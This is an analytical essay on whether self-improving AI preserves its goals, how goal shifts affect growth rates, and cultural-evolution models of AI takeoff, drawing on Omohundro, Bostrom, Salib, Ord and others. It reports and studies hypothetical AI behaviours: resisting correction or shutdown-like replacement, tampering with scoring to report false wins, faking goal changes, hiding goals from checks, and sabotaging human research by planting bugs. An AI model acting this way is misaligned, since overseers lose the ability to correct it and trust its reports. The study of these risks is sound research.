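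Even the realistic agent has drawbacks, because it preserves its goal whether or not the goal is a good one. If its designers got the utility function wrong and try to correct it, the agent will resist. If they meant it to learn its goal gradually, it will prefer to switch the learning off, because it judges any later change by its present goal and so counts the change as a loss.

The theorem also covers less than it may seem to. It assumes that the agent knows exactly what each command will do to it, so it does not cover the upgrade with a 10% risk of hidden damage. It also applies only to changes to the utility function, not to changes to the function's inputs. A realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, much as H59 credited itself with other rules' discoveries. If the chess agent did this, its final goal would always have been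 a high reported score, and its designers would have been mistaken in thinking the goal was good chess.

### Changing a goal in order to serve it

One further assumption in the proof is that the agent's surroundings don't react to its utility function. Omohundro had already seen that they might. In a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, allowed three exceptions to the rule that systems protect their goals:

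- The utility function may refer to itself. A system that values the time during which its stored utility function equals zero should set that function to zero. He considered this too odd to matter.
- The function may take up so much storage that the system gains by deleting parts it doesn't expect to use.
- The system may gain by adding a desire for revenge and letting others see it, because they will then hesitate to attack. He credited this case to Carl Shulman.

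Bostrom's list overlaps with this one, and he adds that an agent might simply want to become a different sort of agent, such as a compassionate one.

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that all of these changes serve the present goal, so they fall under the "unless" in the argument's conclusion. But the changes can still do harm. A system that works inland might delete the part of its goal about protecting coral to save a little memory, and later be put in charge of a harbour. The deletion made sense when the system worked inland, but with that part of its goal gone, the system would have no reason to restore it.

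Of the three exceptions, the one about other agents has the widest consequences. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) devote *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* to it. They argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, would change its goal if it expected the change to serve its old goal better. They add that this will usually require the AGI to care how others treat it, and the others to be able to see at least part of what it wants.

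A system may do better by adopting a new goal than by keeping the old one and acting as if it had changed, because others may respond to the goal itself. Suppose an AGI would gain 10 from Alice's help and promises her a reward that would reduce that gain by 3. Once she has helped, giving her the reward would be a pure loss for the AGI, so she doesn't believe the promise and doesn't help. If the AGI visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, she helps, and the AGI ends up with 7 instead of nothing, judged by its original goals.

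A series of such changes can leave an AI working against its original goal, even if it approves each change. In one of the paper's examples, an AI that wants only paperclips allies itself with one that wants only thumbtacks. To secure the alliance, both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to the two products, because each expects to get more of its own product this way. Then they meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If war would leave 20 of each product, and giving in would leave 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips, then war is worth 20 by the shared goal and giving in is worth 50. Both therefore give in, and the AI that originally wanted only paperclips now works to rid the world of them.

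Each change passed the test in premise 3, because the test goes back only one version. As a remedy, Miller and colleagues suggest adding a rule at the first change that no later change may leave the agent worse off by its original goal. But partners will trust an agent less if it has tied itself to its original goal, and gaining their trust was the reason for changing.

Miller and colleagues argue that how much an AGI would change its goal depends on its competition. They expect an AGI that is by far the most powerful agent to leave its goal alone, one with a few strong peers to make some changes, and one among many close competitors to give up almost its entire goal for whatever helps it survive. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Miller and colleagues object that, in a given environment, a system may choose different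 goals as it gets smarter. If so, self-improvement would produce new final goals even without any error.

This argument rests on game theory, and no experiment supports it. It also works only if others can verify a system's goals. Miller and colleagues admit that a system that can fake a change of goals does better than one that really changes them, and they expect others to look for evidence that is hard to fake. I find the argument strongest for systems whose code others can inspect and weaker for neural networks, because nobody can yet confidently read a network's goals from its weights.

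### Systems without a utility function

A trained network also has no separately stored utility function that it could look up and protect. Whatever goals training produces are spread through the network's weights. Judging a change by present goals is therefore much vaguer for a trained network than for a Gödel machine.

Omohundro thought that a system whose goals were only implicit in its algorithm would make them explicit, because a system that expects its later versions to make changes has reason to state clearly what those changes are for. He also expected such systems to remove inconsistencies in their preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel from one city to the next forever. A system that removed all such inconsistencies would act as if it had a single utility function.

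Bostrom doubts that the pressure is so general. An agent that doesn't expect anybody to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and avoids the effort of removing them. I would add that writing the goals down may change them. Suppose training has left the laboratory's system with tendencies to raise its score, to keep tidy records and to produce work that graders like. These have rarely conflicted, so its past behaviour doesn't determine how much weight each should get when they do. Stating the system's goals requires choosing these weights, and many choices fit its past behaviour equally well.

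*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from this kind of muddle. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Omohundro that a system uses its present preferences to decide what to become, but they think an AI's first preferences will partly conflict, and that the AI will resolve the conflicts using other preferences from the same mixed set. Small early differences could then lead to very different results. After enough changes, the system would reach what they call reflective equilibrium, where its core preferences barely change. On this account, goals shift first and stabilize later, and the goal-preservation argument describes only the later stage.

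Their main example is curiosity. A system might start with a general urge to explore, and later become able to calculate how much a piece of information is worth. If it doesn't value the urge for its own sake, it may remove the urge and rely on the calculation. They say the same could happen to early traces of kindness. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that an AI will correct whatever it considers a flaw, but need not consider indifference to people a flaw.

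The example is weaker evidence than it seems. If the urge to explore was only a means of learning useful things, then replacing it with something better changes an instrumental goal, and nobody disputes that such goals can change. If exploring was a final goal, premise 3 gives the system a reason to keep it. The interesting cases are those in which nothing in the system determines whether the goal was instrumental or final. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to expect such cases in trained networks, but they have less evidence that the shifts would be large. A system whose tendencies mostly agreed at the start might settle on goals close to its original ones. Much of their evidence about reflection also comes from people, including some who trace their philosophy of life to a single thought at the age of six.

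Some philosophers go further and hold that a mind could revise its final goals because of something it came to understand. In 2020 Wolfhart Totschnig argued that a fully autonomous AI is one that chooses its own goal. He wrote that the usual claim that no AI could rationally do this rests on doubtful assumptions about what goals are, and that a general AI may well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops.

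The usual objection is that the AI would need some standard for preferring the new goal. If it already has that standard, then the standard was its real final goal. If it has none, the change just happens to it. This works against an agent with a complete utility function, but applied to people, it would rule out changes of goal that seem to happen. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that people listen to arguments against goals that seem final, and that some are moved by them, as when someone who never cared about slavery comes to think that it matters. One can always say that such a person had a deeper goal from the beginning. Bostrom gives a similar explanation of people who decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake. He suggests that they may have wanted to become that kind of person. Because an explanation like this can be made to fit any case after the fact,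 it is of little use for predicting how someone's goals will change.

Totschnig's claim seems most plausible to me when applied to de Blanc's problem. A system that learns a great deal about birds has to reinterpret "species", and its new understanding then changes its goal, or at least what the goal amounts to in practice. This can happen without the system discovering a better goal, and it gives no reason to expect that people will like the result.

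In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (2025), Willem Fourie takes almost the opposite view from Totschnig. He draws on Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have their own ends, and artefacts, whose ends come from their makers and users. A bed, for example, is for sleeping on only because people made it for that. Fourie classes AI systems as artefacts, even when they modify themselves. This classification may be right, but a laboratory can't use it to predict whether the tenth version of its system will pursue the same goals as the first. Fourie also allows that training, users' requests and the setting in which a system runs can combine by chance to produce goal-like behaviour that nobody built in.

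An experiment could help separate these claims. Engineers could take two copies of a system, teach the first a large body of new facts while preventing it from changing itself in any other way, and let the second rewrite itself without new facts. If understanding drives the change in goals, the first copy's goals should change. If the change comes from a system sorting out its own conflicting preferences, the second copy's goals should change, and they should change more in systems whose tendencies conflicted more to begin with. The rewriting is the difficult part, because according to Yudkowsky and Soares, the AI systems of 2025 understood their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons, and could not remake themselves at will.

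## Whether new goals would slow self-improvement, 2004 to 2026

A new goal slows self-improvement only if it takes resources that would otherwise have raised the system's capability. This can't be determined from whether the system preserves its goals. A system may improve as fast as before even after its goal has changed completely, or spend most of its computing time on other work while keeping the same final goal through every rewrite. The amount of slowing depends on how large a share of resources is diverted and whether that share grows.

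### What a given diversion costs

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, gives a sense of the sizes involved. Let C be a system's capability, s the share of its resources that it diverts, and a a number that sets the overall pace:

dC/dt = a(1 − s)C^p

The left side is the speed at which capability grows. The exponent p describes how much capability helps with further improvement. If p = 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, so its capability doubles at regular intervals. Suppose capability starts at 1 and doubles every four months when the system diverts nothing.

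| Diverted share | Doubling time | Capability after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 64 |
| 15% (the archive) | 4.7 months | 34 |
| 30% | 5.7 months | 18 |
| 90% | 40 months | 1.5 |

The archive slows the system only slightly over the two months of the laboratory's project, leaving it 34% more capable than it began instead of 41%. Diverting the same 15% for two years lowers its final capability by nearly half, but the system still reaches 64, about four months late. For any value of p, a system that diverts a constant share s keeps growing but takes 1/(1 − s) times as long to reach a given level.

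Growth can stop if the diverted share, s, keeps rising. Suppose each gain in capability, C, brings new interests, so that s rises in proportion to C, starting at 1%. At a capability of 100, the system would divert everything. Capability reaches 39 after two years and 98 after four, compared with 64 and 4,096 without diversion. Growth stops only if the share approaches 100%. If the share rises to 50% and stays there, the doubling time goes from four months to eight and growth continues.

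The earlier example, in which a 15% loss made improvement gradually stop, assumed that each improvement led to others only once. In this model, an improvement speeds up research for as long as the system runs. A constant diversion can stop growth if gains don't last, for instance because tricks that work on one generation of models fail on the next.

### Returns to research

The philosopher Toby Ord analyses equations of this kind, without a term for diversion, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). When the exponent is 0, capability grows linearly. At 1/2 it grows with the square of time, and at 1 it grows exponentially. Above 1 the curve has a vertical asymptote, so the model gives infinite capability on a definite date. Ord takes this as a sign that the model must break down before then.

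In models borrowed from growth economics, the exponent is 1 + λ − β. The term β measures how much harder ideas become to find once the easy ones are gone. The term λ is at most 1, because doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles their output when they duplicate each other's work.

Because of this duplication, diverting effort from research slows progress less. If λ is 1/2, a system that cuts its research effort to 70% still progresses at 84% of its original speed, since 0.84 is about the square root of 0.7. A four-month doubling time then becomes 4.8 months, rather than the 5.7 it would be without duplication. If the system diverts 90% of its effort, its capability doubles in under 13 months rather than 40.

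Ord also considers growth that levels off. He subtracts a term that rises with the square of capability, which he explains by a system running out of room for improvement or being hampered by its own size and complexity. The equation is the same if the share of effort diverted from self-improvement rises in proportion to capability, so an observer can't tell from the flattening curve whether the system is running out of ideas or spending its effort elsewhere.

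Diverting effort to new goals also might not slow a system enough to protect people. Ord points out that self-improvement could be dangerous even if it only sped up research by a constant factor. At ten times the former speed, a decade of progress takes one year. A system that diverted 30% of its effort would make the same progress in about 17 months.

### Reasons to expect little diversion

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more capability, so a system with a new goal may do best to postpone working on it. Suppose the system wants to compile as large an archive as it can within 24 months. One unit is what the original system could compile in a month. If the system works on the archive full time throughout, it compiles 24 units. If it spends a steady 30% of its time on the archive and the rest improving itself, it compiles 43. It compiles the most, about 136 units, if it spends the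 first 18 months only on improving itself and the last six only on the archive.

For a year and a half, this system's usage logs would look just like those of a system whose only goal was self-improvement. Low diversion is therefore poor evidence that a system has no new goal, and it doesn't guarantee that diversion will stay low.

Competition is the other main reason. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines a world of uploads, human minds copied into computers. Some uploads buy arithmetic, language skills and even personal decisions from specialised suppliers. Others prefer to do these things themselves, and they lose out over time because they are less efficient. In another scenario, constant drudgery replaces love, art and play. Bostrom offers these as possibilities, not forecasts, and he is concerned with what would make such a future worth having. But the same competitive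 pressure applies to any system that spends resources on something that doesn't help it compete.

Two hypothetical systems start out equal, with p = 1 and a doubling time of four months without diversion. One diverts nothing and the other diverts 30%. After two years they have 64 and 18 times their starting capability, so the diverting system holds about 22% of their total capability. After four years it holds 8%.

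The system that diverts resources to other goals is still growing, and nobody has taken anything from it. Bostrom distinguishes this sense of being outcompeted, in which an agent's share of the total keeps shrinking, from the usual evolutionary sense, in which the agent loses its resources and dies out. He doubts that less efficient agents could keep their property forever, and even if they did, their rivals would get most of the resources that nobody yet owned. Agents who foresaw this might cut back on their other pursuits before anybody overtook them.

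How far the diverting system's share falls depends on the returns to research. In the following cases, a is the same as before.

| p | Growth without diversion | Share held by the system that diverts 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | With the square of time | 39% after 24 months, and never below 33% |
| 1 | Exponential | 22% after 24 months, falling towards zero |
| 2 | Vertical asymptote after 5.8 months | Close to zero as its rival nears the asymptote |

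If self-improvement has strongly diminishing returns, a system with other interests can survive indefinitely alongside one that pursues only self-improvement, as long as its rival doesn't attack it. Competition eliminates systems with other interests only if improvement compounds strongly, which is also the condition for an intelligence explosion.

Competition may also favour traits other than capability. EURISKO's rules competed for worth, and the rule H59 rose almost to the top by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. AI companies compete for customers and investors, so a system that spends some effort on looking impressive may beat one that spends it all on getting better. Serving customers also diverts effort from self-improvement, but a company whose model served none might soon be unable to pay for chips. The most competitive systems therefore probably divert some of their effort.

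Bostrom also considers whether advanced agents might keep some wasteful habits as signals. A peacock's tail, for example, wastes resources, but it shows peahens that the peacock is fit enough to survive with it. Bostrom is sceptical of this possibility for advanced agents, partly because an auditor who could inspect an agent directly would provide the same information using fewer resources.

### When one system has no rivals

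Competition can't keep diversion low without rivals. Bostrom defines a "singleton" as a world order with one independent decision-maker at the top, such as a world government, a permanent alliance of the leading powers or a superintelligent machine. A singleton could spend 90% of its resources on poetry and no rival would overtake it. If a regional power did the same, other powers that spent less on poetry would outgrow it.

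A singleton would still have to prevent competition from restarting inside it. If a dominant AI ran a million copies of itself and some of them became systems whose main goal was to get more computing time, those copies might gradually crowd out the rest.

A large lead may be enough even without a singleton. With p = 1, a system that diverts 30% but starts out eight times as capable as a rival that diverts nothing stays ahead for 40 months. If it uses that time to block the rival's access to chips, the competition ends before diverting the 30% has put it at a serious disadvantage. The argument from competition is therefore weakest in the future that Good described, where one machine is far more capable than everything else.

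Bostrom describes another way less efficient agents could survive. As coalitions formed in a struggle over resources, they would bargain for allies, and some agents with other interests might join the side that eventually won. If advanced agents could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, these members would be secure from then on. People can't make such promises, so human politics may be a poor guide.

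### Reasons to expect a lot of diversion

A system has little use for more capability once it has reached its goal. If its only goal is to complete an archive, the argument that capability helps with almost any goal gives it no reason to keep improving once the archive is complete. Schmidhuber's machine, which might delete its own proof searcher once it had found the best action to repeat, is an extreme case. But a goal that looks easy to finish may have no clear end. Salib mentions an AI told to clean the dust from a single room, which might use a large share of the world's resources to check repeatedly that no speck remained. Such a system might seek more capability to check better, or it might use all its resources on checking.

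Other goals require work now. A system whose goal is to keep a hospital's equipment running can't ignore the hospital for 18 months while it improves itself. A system would also start work sooner if it valued later work less. In the archive example, a system that valued each month's work 10% less than the previous month's would still improve itself for about 15 months before starting on the archive. At 20%, it would start on the first day, because its capability wouldn't grow fast enough to make up for the wait.

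An AI that tries to keep its goals has to check that its successor shares them, and this can take up a growing share of the time between improvements. Ord recounts a model that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, published in 1985. In the model, an AI takes over the research that doubles the speed of computers. Each doubling makes the AI run twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. If the AI also spent one month after every doubling checking the faster version before handing over to it, that month would be a larger share of each successive cycle.

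| Doubling | Research | Checking | Share of the time spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 1 month | 4% |
| 4th | 3 months | 1 month | 25% |
| 6th | about 3 weeks | 1 month | 57% |
| 10th | about 1½ days | 1 month | 96% |

Any minimum length for a round of improvement removes the vertical asymptote, because Ord proves that growth can have one only if the time for each round shrinks to zero fast enough. Growth still continues, settling at almost one doubling a month, compared with one every two years at the start. Ord considers such a minimum very likely even without checks on goals, because training a model or building a chip factory takes time.

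The effect also depends on whether checking speeds up too. If the checks are calculations, and each faster version completes them in half the time, they add only two months in total and the asymptote returns. If they require watching how a successor behaves in the outside world for weeks, a faster computer doesn't shorten them.

The system may gain a great deal in return. In a footnote about colonising space, Bostrom suggests tightening the checks on each generation as technology improves, so that the chance of a defector approaches zero. If the risk started at 10% and halved with every upgrade, instead of staying constant as in the earlier example, the goal would have about an 81% chance of surviving no matter how many upgrades followed.

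### Would an AI decline to improve itself?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, expects self-improvement to halt for a time because an AI would find it too hard to check whether an improved version would keep its goals. The old goals would cause this slowdown, because the AI would hold back to protect them.

He argues that the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI apply equally to an AI thinking of building a successor. Suppose people train an AI to make paperclips. If its goal is to make them itself, a more capable AI with a copy of that goal would compete with it for steel. Giving both systems the same measure of success doesn't solve the problem, because training may leave a system with a goal that only resembles the one its designers rewarded. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal into paperclips. Its successor discovers that casting is more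 efficient, earns more reward for it in training, and comes to value casting. The successor is better by the official measure, but the first AI would see casting as a waste of metal.

The best evidence for this part comes from an experiment in which an AI in a virtual world was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. The researchers then moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. An AI can't simply copy such a goal into its successor, because it can't separate the goal from the rest of its weights.

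Salib next claims that an AI would notice this danger before it could remove it. Three abilities matter: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor, which means ensuring that it has the goals the AI wants. An AI that can align its successors can improve itself without this risk, while one that recognises the risk but can't yet align them will wait. Of the six orders in which these abilities could appear, Salib considers recognition, then self-improvement, then alignment by far the most likely. He reasons that an AI must understand goals and capability to improve itself on purpose, and that this understanding is enough to see the risk. He expects alignment to come last because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build a capable AI with particular goals. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly the human level, at least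 if the AIs can influence it.

Finally, Salib claims that AIs could all keep to this policy, even though an arms race might push each of them to break it. They might show each other their code, or predict each other because they are exact copies. It would also help that there would be only a few of them at first. Salib adds that they might sabotage human research, for example by corrupting data or planting bugs, to stop people from building the dangerous successor instead.

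The claim about fear is strongest for large changes, such as training a new model from scratch. An AI could avoid much of the danger by making small changes and testing each one. Bostrom suggests a suitable arrangement for uploads, in which a mind copies itself before making changes and gives the unchanged copy authority to undo them if it disapproves of the result. Small risks still add up over many changes. Two hundred changes that each add 1% to capability would make the system about seven times as capable, but if each had a 0.1% chance of ruining the goal, the goal would have an 82% chance of surviving them all. The copy may also fail to spot a successor that is clever enough to hide its goals.

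Running faster seems safer still, because the same weights on a faster chip have the same goals. Salib accepts that this is relatively low-risk, but argues that an AI might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice and prevent. Salib adds that a mind running at a very different speed might develop new priorities, as a human brain emulated at enormous speed probably would if the world around it seemed very slow.

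His answer about the factory addresses whether people could stop the AI, not whether the AI would want to improve itself. It also doesn't cover better software. An AI could rewrite the code that runs it so that the same weights give the same outputs in half the time, and confirm this by comparing the outputs. The point about new priorities is reasonable if the AI becomes a million times faster, but much less so if it becomes two or three times faster.

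This exception matters because speed is the only thing that improves in Solomonoff's model. Several of the recent models Ord discusses are also about AI labour becoming cheaper and more plentiful rather than more intelligent. An AI could in principle improve a great deal without changing its goals, though perhaps only up to a point. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing would make present designs good at tasks where no program can score the result.

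More copies would also help, and they would begin with identical goals. Salib objects that a goal such as "maximise the metal that *I* bend" turns every copy into a rival, and that large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended. To guard against this, an AI could delete each copy after it finished a task. Salib's argument depends more than he acknowledges on whether trained systems have goals that refer to themselves in this way, which experiments could test.

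The claim about the order of abilities has a different weakness, which is that it applies only to an AI that decides for itself whether to improve. Salib allows that people might build a system with no awareness of its own goals and use it to improve AI. He calls this a serious danger but doesn't count it as self-improvement. As of late 2026, people directed most AI research done by AI, so continued progress that year doesn't refute his prediction. For the same reason, his argument offers little support for expecting a slowdown while people remain in charge.

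An AI may also recognise a risk and still take it. Salib mentions that people tend to stop running an old model once they develop a better one. He treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it could equally be a reason for them to gamble on self-improvement. If an AI has a 60% chance of being replaced, and an upgrade would double its capability and remove that threat, it will accept any risk to its goal below 80%. Without the threat of replacement, the limit would be 50%.

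The claim about cooperation is also in tension with the claim about fear. AIs have reason to fear their successors because nobody can read goals from a network's weights, yet they are supposed to trust each other by showing their code. Salib admits in a footnote that reading that code may be a hard problem. If AIs solved it, they could probably check their successors too, and would no longer need to hold back. Otherwise, they would have to rely on being few or identical, which wouldn't last long if people kept building new models. An AI that then broke the agreement would pull ahead of the others, much as the single-minded system outgrew the one that diverted 30%.

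## Cultural evolution as a model of fast growth, 2007 to 2020

The arguments about diversion so far treat self-improvement as work that one system does on itself with its own resources, but human capability did not grow that way. A child born today probably has much the same brain as the first modern humans, and will be able to do far more, mainly because other people have so much to teach. Between 2007 and 2020, several writers on AI tried to work out what this implies for machines. If better brains explain human success, a better design might put one machine far ahead of all others. But if people succeeded by building up a stock of shared skills, growth across many systems seems likelier, and a stray goal in one of them would do the rest little harm.

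### How copying builds up skill

Much of the theory comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. In a passage quoted in *Trust and Cooperation*, they define culture as information that people acquire from others, for instance through teaching or imitation, and that can affect their behavior.

*Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* uses arrowheads to show how such information evolves. Their shape varies a little, by accident or because somebody tries something new. If young hunters copy the arrowheads of successful hunters, the shapes that work best become more common. This depends on whom people copy. If everyone copied the majority, a better arrowhead would never spread, because it starts out rare.

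Skill accumulates because each generation starts where the last one stopped. Someone working alone might find three improvements to a bow in a lifetime, which are lost when that person dies. If apprentices copy the best bow in the village and each generation adds three improvements, the bow has sixty after twenty generations, minus any that apprentices failed to learn. In this way, people of modest intelligence can produce tools and practices "far more sophisticated than any single genius could invent", according to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*.

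Some of these practices work even though the people who follow them don't know why. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and cooks make it edible by long leaching and toasting. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over time, so a clever cook who skipped a step to save work would notice nothing wrong. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives this example, and he also uses cases of lost explorers to argue that people have come to depend entirely on accumulated knowledge to survive.

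Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, tested part of this in a computer-based experiment where people and simple learning programs built virtual artefacts. Groups built more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time. They did best when they could easily learn from others, and when the population was large and only partly connected. Individual reasoning also played an important part in producing the innovations, so the experiment does not support the idea that culture makes intelligence unimportant.

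### Henrich's model of gain and loss

If a skill passes from one individual to the next, and each learner has a 90% chance of picking it up correctly, it lasts for ten holders on average. At 95%, it lasts for twenty. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) makes this point in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, drawing on work by Lewis and Laland, and infers that culture may quite abruptly become much more useful once a species copies well enough.

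Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that people in Tasmania lost a series of valuable skills and technologies over about 8,000 years before Europeans arrived. He attributed the loss to too few people learning from each other.

In his model, N people each try to copy the most skilled person among them. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are hard to learn. The results also vary, and β measures how much. They follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a long tail of unusually good results. Now and then a learner surpasses the master, and everybody copies that learner in the next round. The average change in skill per round is:

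Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here ε is about 0.577 and ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. The first term is the loss in copying. The term βε appears because the long tail raises the average result above the typical one. The term β ln N is the expected gap between the best of N learners and the average.

Skill holds steady when gains and losses cancel, which happens at N = e^(α/β − ε). This threshold is about 616 learners if α is seven times β, and about 1,674 if it is eight times β. At the seven-to-one ratio, a group of 1,000 gains 0.48β per round and a group of 300 loses 0.72β, although the people in both groups are equally able. The smaller group produces too few lucky or inventive learners to make up for what the others fail to learn.

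### Disputes over population size

The evidence for this effect is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more varied and complex tools for getting food. But in surveys of hunter-gatherers, the risk of food shortage predicted tool complexity better than population density did. *Expanding the causal menu* reports these surveys and quotes Collard and others as concluding that more than two-thirds of the tests so far do not support the population-size hypothesis.

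The Tasmanian case is disputed. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review noting that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on making stone tools, clothes and canoes. The paper also describes a paper-plane experiment in which participants learned from one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distance improved over the generations only for those who learned from one, and they did no better than people practising alone. Participants with more planes to study may have had too much to keep in mind to pick out what was worth copying.

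Critics also doubt the mathematics. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports Bentley and O'Brien's suggestion that the result depends on two assumptions: that skill has an unusually long upper tail, and that learners strongly prefer to copy the most skilled people. If the copies had the same average and spread but followed an ordinary bell curve, which lacks the long tail, the threshold would rise from 616 to about two million.

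This weakens the claim that adding learners reliably speeds up cultural accumulation, a claim someone would need to predict what a million copies of an AI could do. It casts little doubt on the idea that culture accumulates through copying.

### A community of scientists

Hall's 2007 reply to the bootstrap fallacy also relies on this kind of accumulation. He argued that a scientific community can learn without limit even if its members can't. The community outlives its members, and sometimes a maverick overturns its accepted theories, as Alfred Wegener did with continental drift. Hall concluded that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can also build one that emulates the scientific community and could improve without limit.

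Science would have grown the same way over the past few centuries if it had a very high ceiling, so Hall's claim that it has none is more of a conjecture than he allows. His conclusion about speed is more useful here. He expected a takeoff, the period in which AI moves far beyond people, to be slower than others feared, because he thought human-level AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before each improvement could lead to further ones without limit.

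Hall also expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But programming became one of the things AI did best, which removed one cause of delay. His own estimates of hardware growth also gave reason to expect faster progress. He calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run a thousand times as fast at the same cost and could produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks. A community of such programs might need very little time to do what took human science a century.

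Hall also compared modern humans with Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10% larger than ours but whose technology, by his account, stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years. He inferred that modern humans had a general learning ability that Neanderthals lacked. Under Henrich's model, Neanderthals could instead have been as able as modern humans but lost improvements as fast as they made them, if they lived in smaller or more isolated groups.

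### Many small insights or better brains

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from an argument the two had in late 2008. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly. Robin Hanson, an economist, began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help improve each other. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan could work.

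Hanson thought the inventor Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this kind of self-improvement. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. It had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson believed a few key insights were not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

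Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor can use its output to produce the next output. Engelbart's engineers had better tools but the same brains, whereas an AI that improved its own design would have a better designer for the next round. He thought this difference explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

Language, writing and other things people learned from each other fed back into their abilities within a lifetime, but people never redesigned their brains. By Yudkowsky's own criterion, then, culture should get much of the credit. He can still answer that chimpanzees had plenty of time to build up a culture like ours and did not, so something about human brains must have come first.

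The two also disagreed about how far one competitor would pull ahead. Hanson listed conditions that favour a single winner, such as when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when rivals can't copy discoveries. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every other, but farming and industry spread to many peoples, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. An AI laboratory that can keep its best methods secret would be closer to the case of the first form of life.

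In a 2013 paper that closes the collection, Yudkowsky turned the dispute into a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. If a system uses its intelligence to obtain more computing power or better algorithms, how much more intelligent does it become? He took human evolution as evidence that the returns could be high, arguing that improvements in brains had brought increasing returns in fitness. But a better brain is more useful when there is more to learn. Someone able to master a hundred skills gains little in a group that has only ten to teach. If brains and culture grew together, the fossil record can't show what better brains would have achieved without the growth in culture.

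The AI researcher François Chollet went further in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in civilisation, and that a single brain, human or artificial, could not design an intelligence greater than itself. He thought civilisation could, but added that systems which improve themselves, such as science, tend to progress at a steady pace because each gain runs into new bottlenecks. The argument works well against an isolated machine, but an AI that has access to all human writing and can run as a community already has much of what Chollet says a single brain lacks.

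### Whether the human jump would recur

By 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano had replaced Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) answered the argument that because people became enormously more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years, AI could make a similar leap.

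He answered that natural selection had never favoured technology or culture in chimpanzees. It favours whatever helps an individual leave descendants now, and passing on knowledge mostly helps others. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture could therefore go unused for a long time. Once selection began to favour culture, capability rose sharply. Developers, by contrast, select AI systems for usefulness all along, so they should find such changes early and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

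Ngo called this the changing selection pressures argument and was only partly convinced. He put a 45% probability on the idea that other animals lack advanced culture mainly because evolution did not select for it, and 40% on the idea that it would not be very useful to them without better memory, reasoning or social skills. If the second idea is right, the usefulness of culture can jump once a species, or an AI, has those other abilities.

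He also doubted that developers would avoid similar oversights. Researchers had dismissed neural networks for years after an influential critique by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Training now determines most of a system's design, and developers may train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the resulting skills carry over. A reader of Ngo's post replied that this misses the main point, because even clumsy developers would see usefulness rise gradually as long as they kept judging their systems by it.

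That reply is persuasive about usefulness but about little else. Christiano himself noted that a technology's features change rapidly all the time when nobody is optimising them. An AI's goals could be such a feature. A laboratory might see its system's test scores climb steadily for a year while the system's habits and aims changed abruptly, because nobody was selecting for those.

### A step that can happen only once

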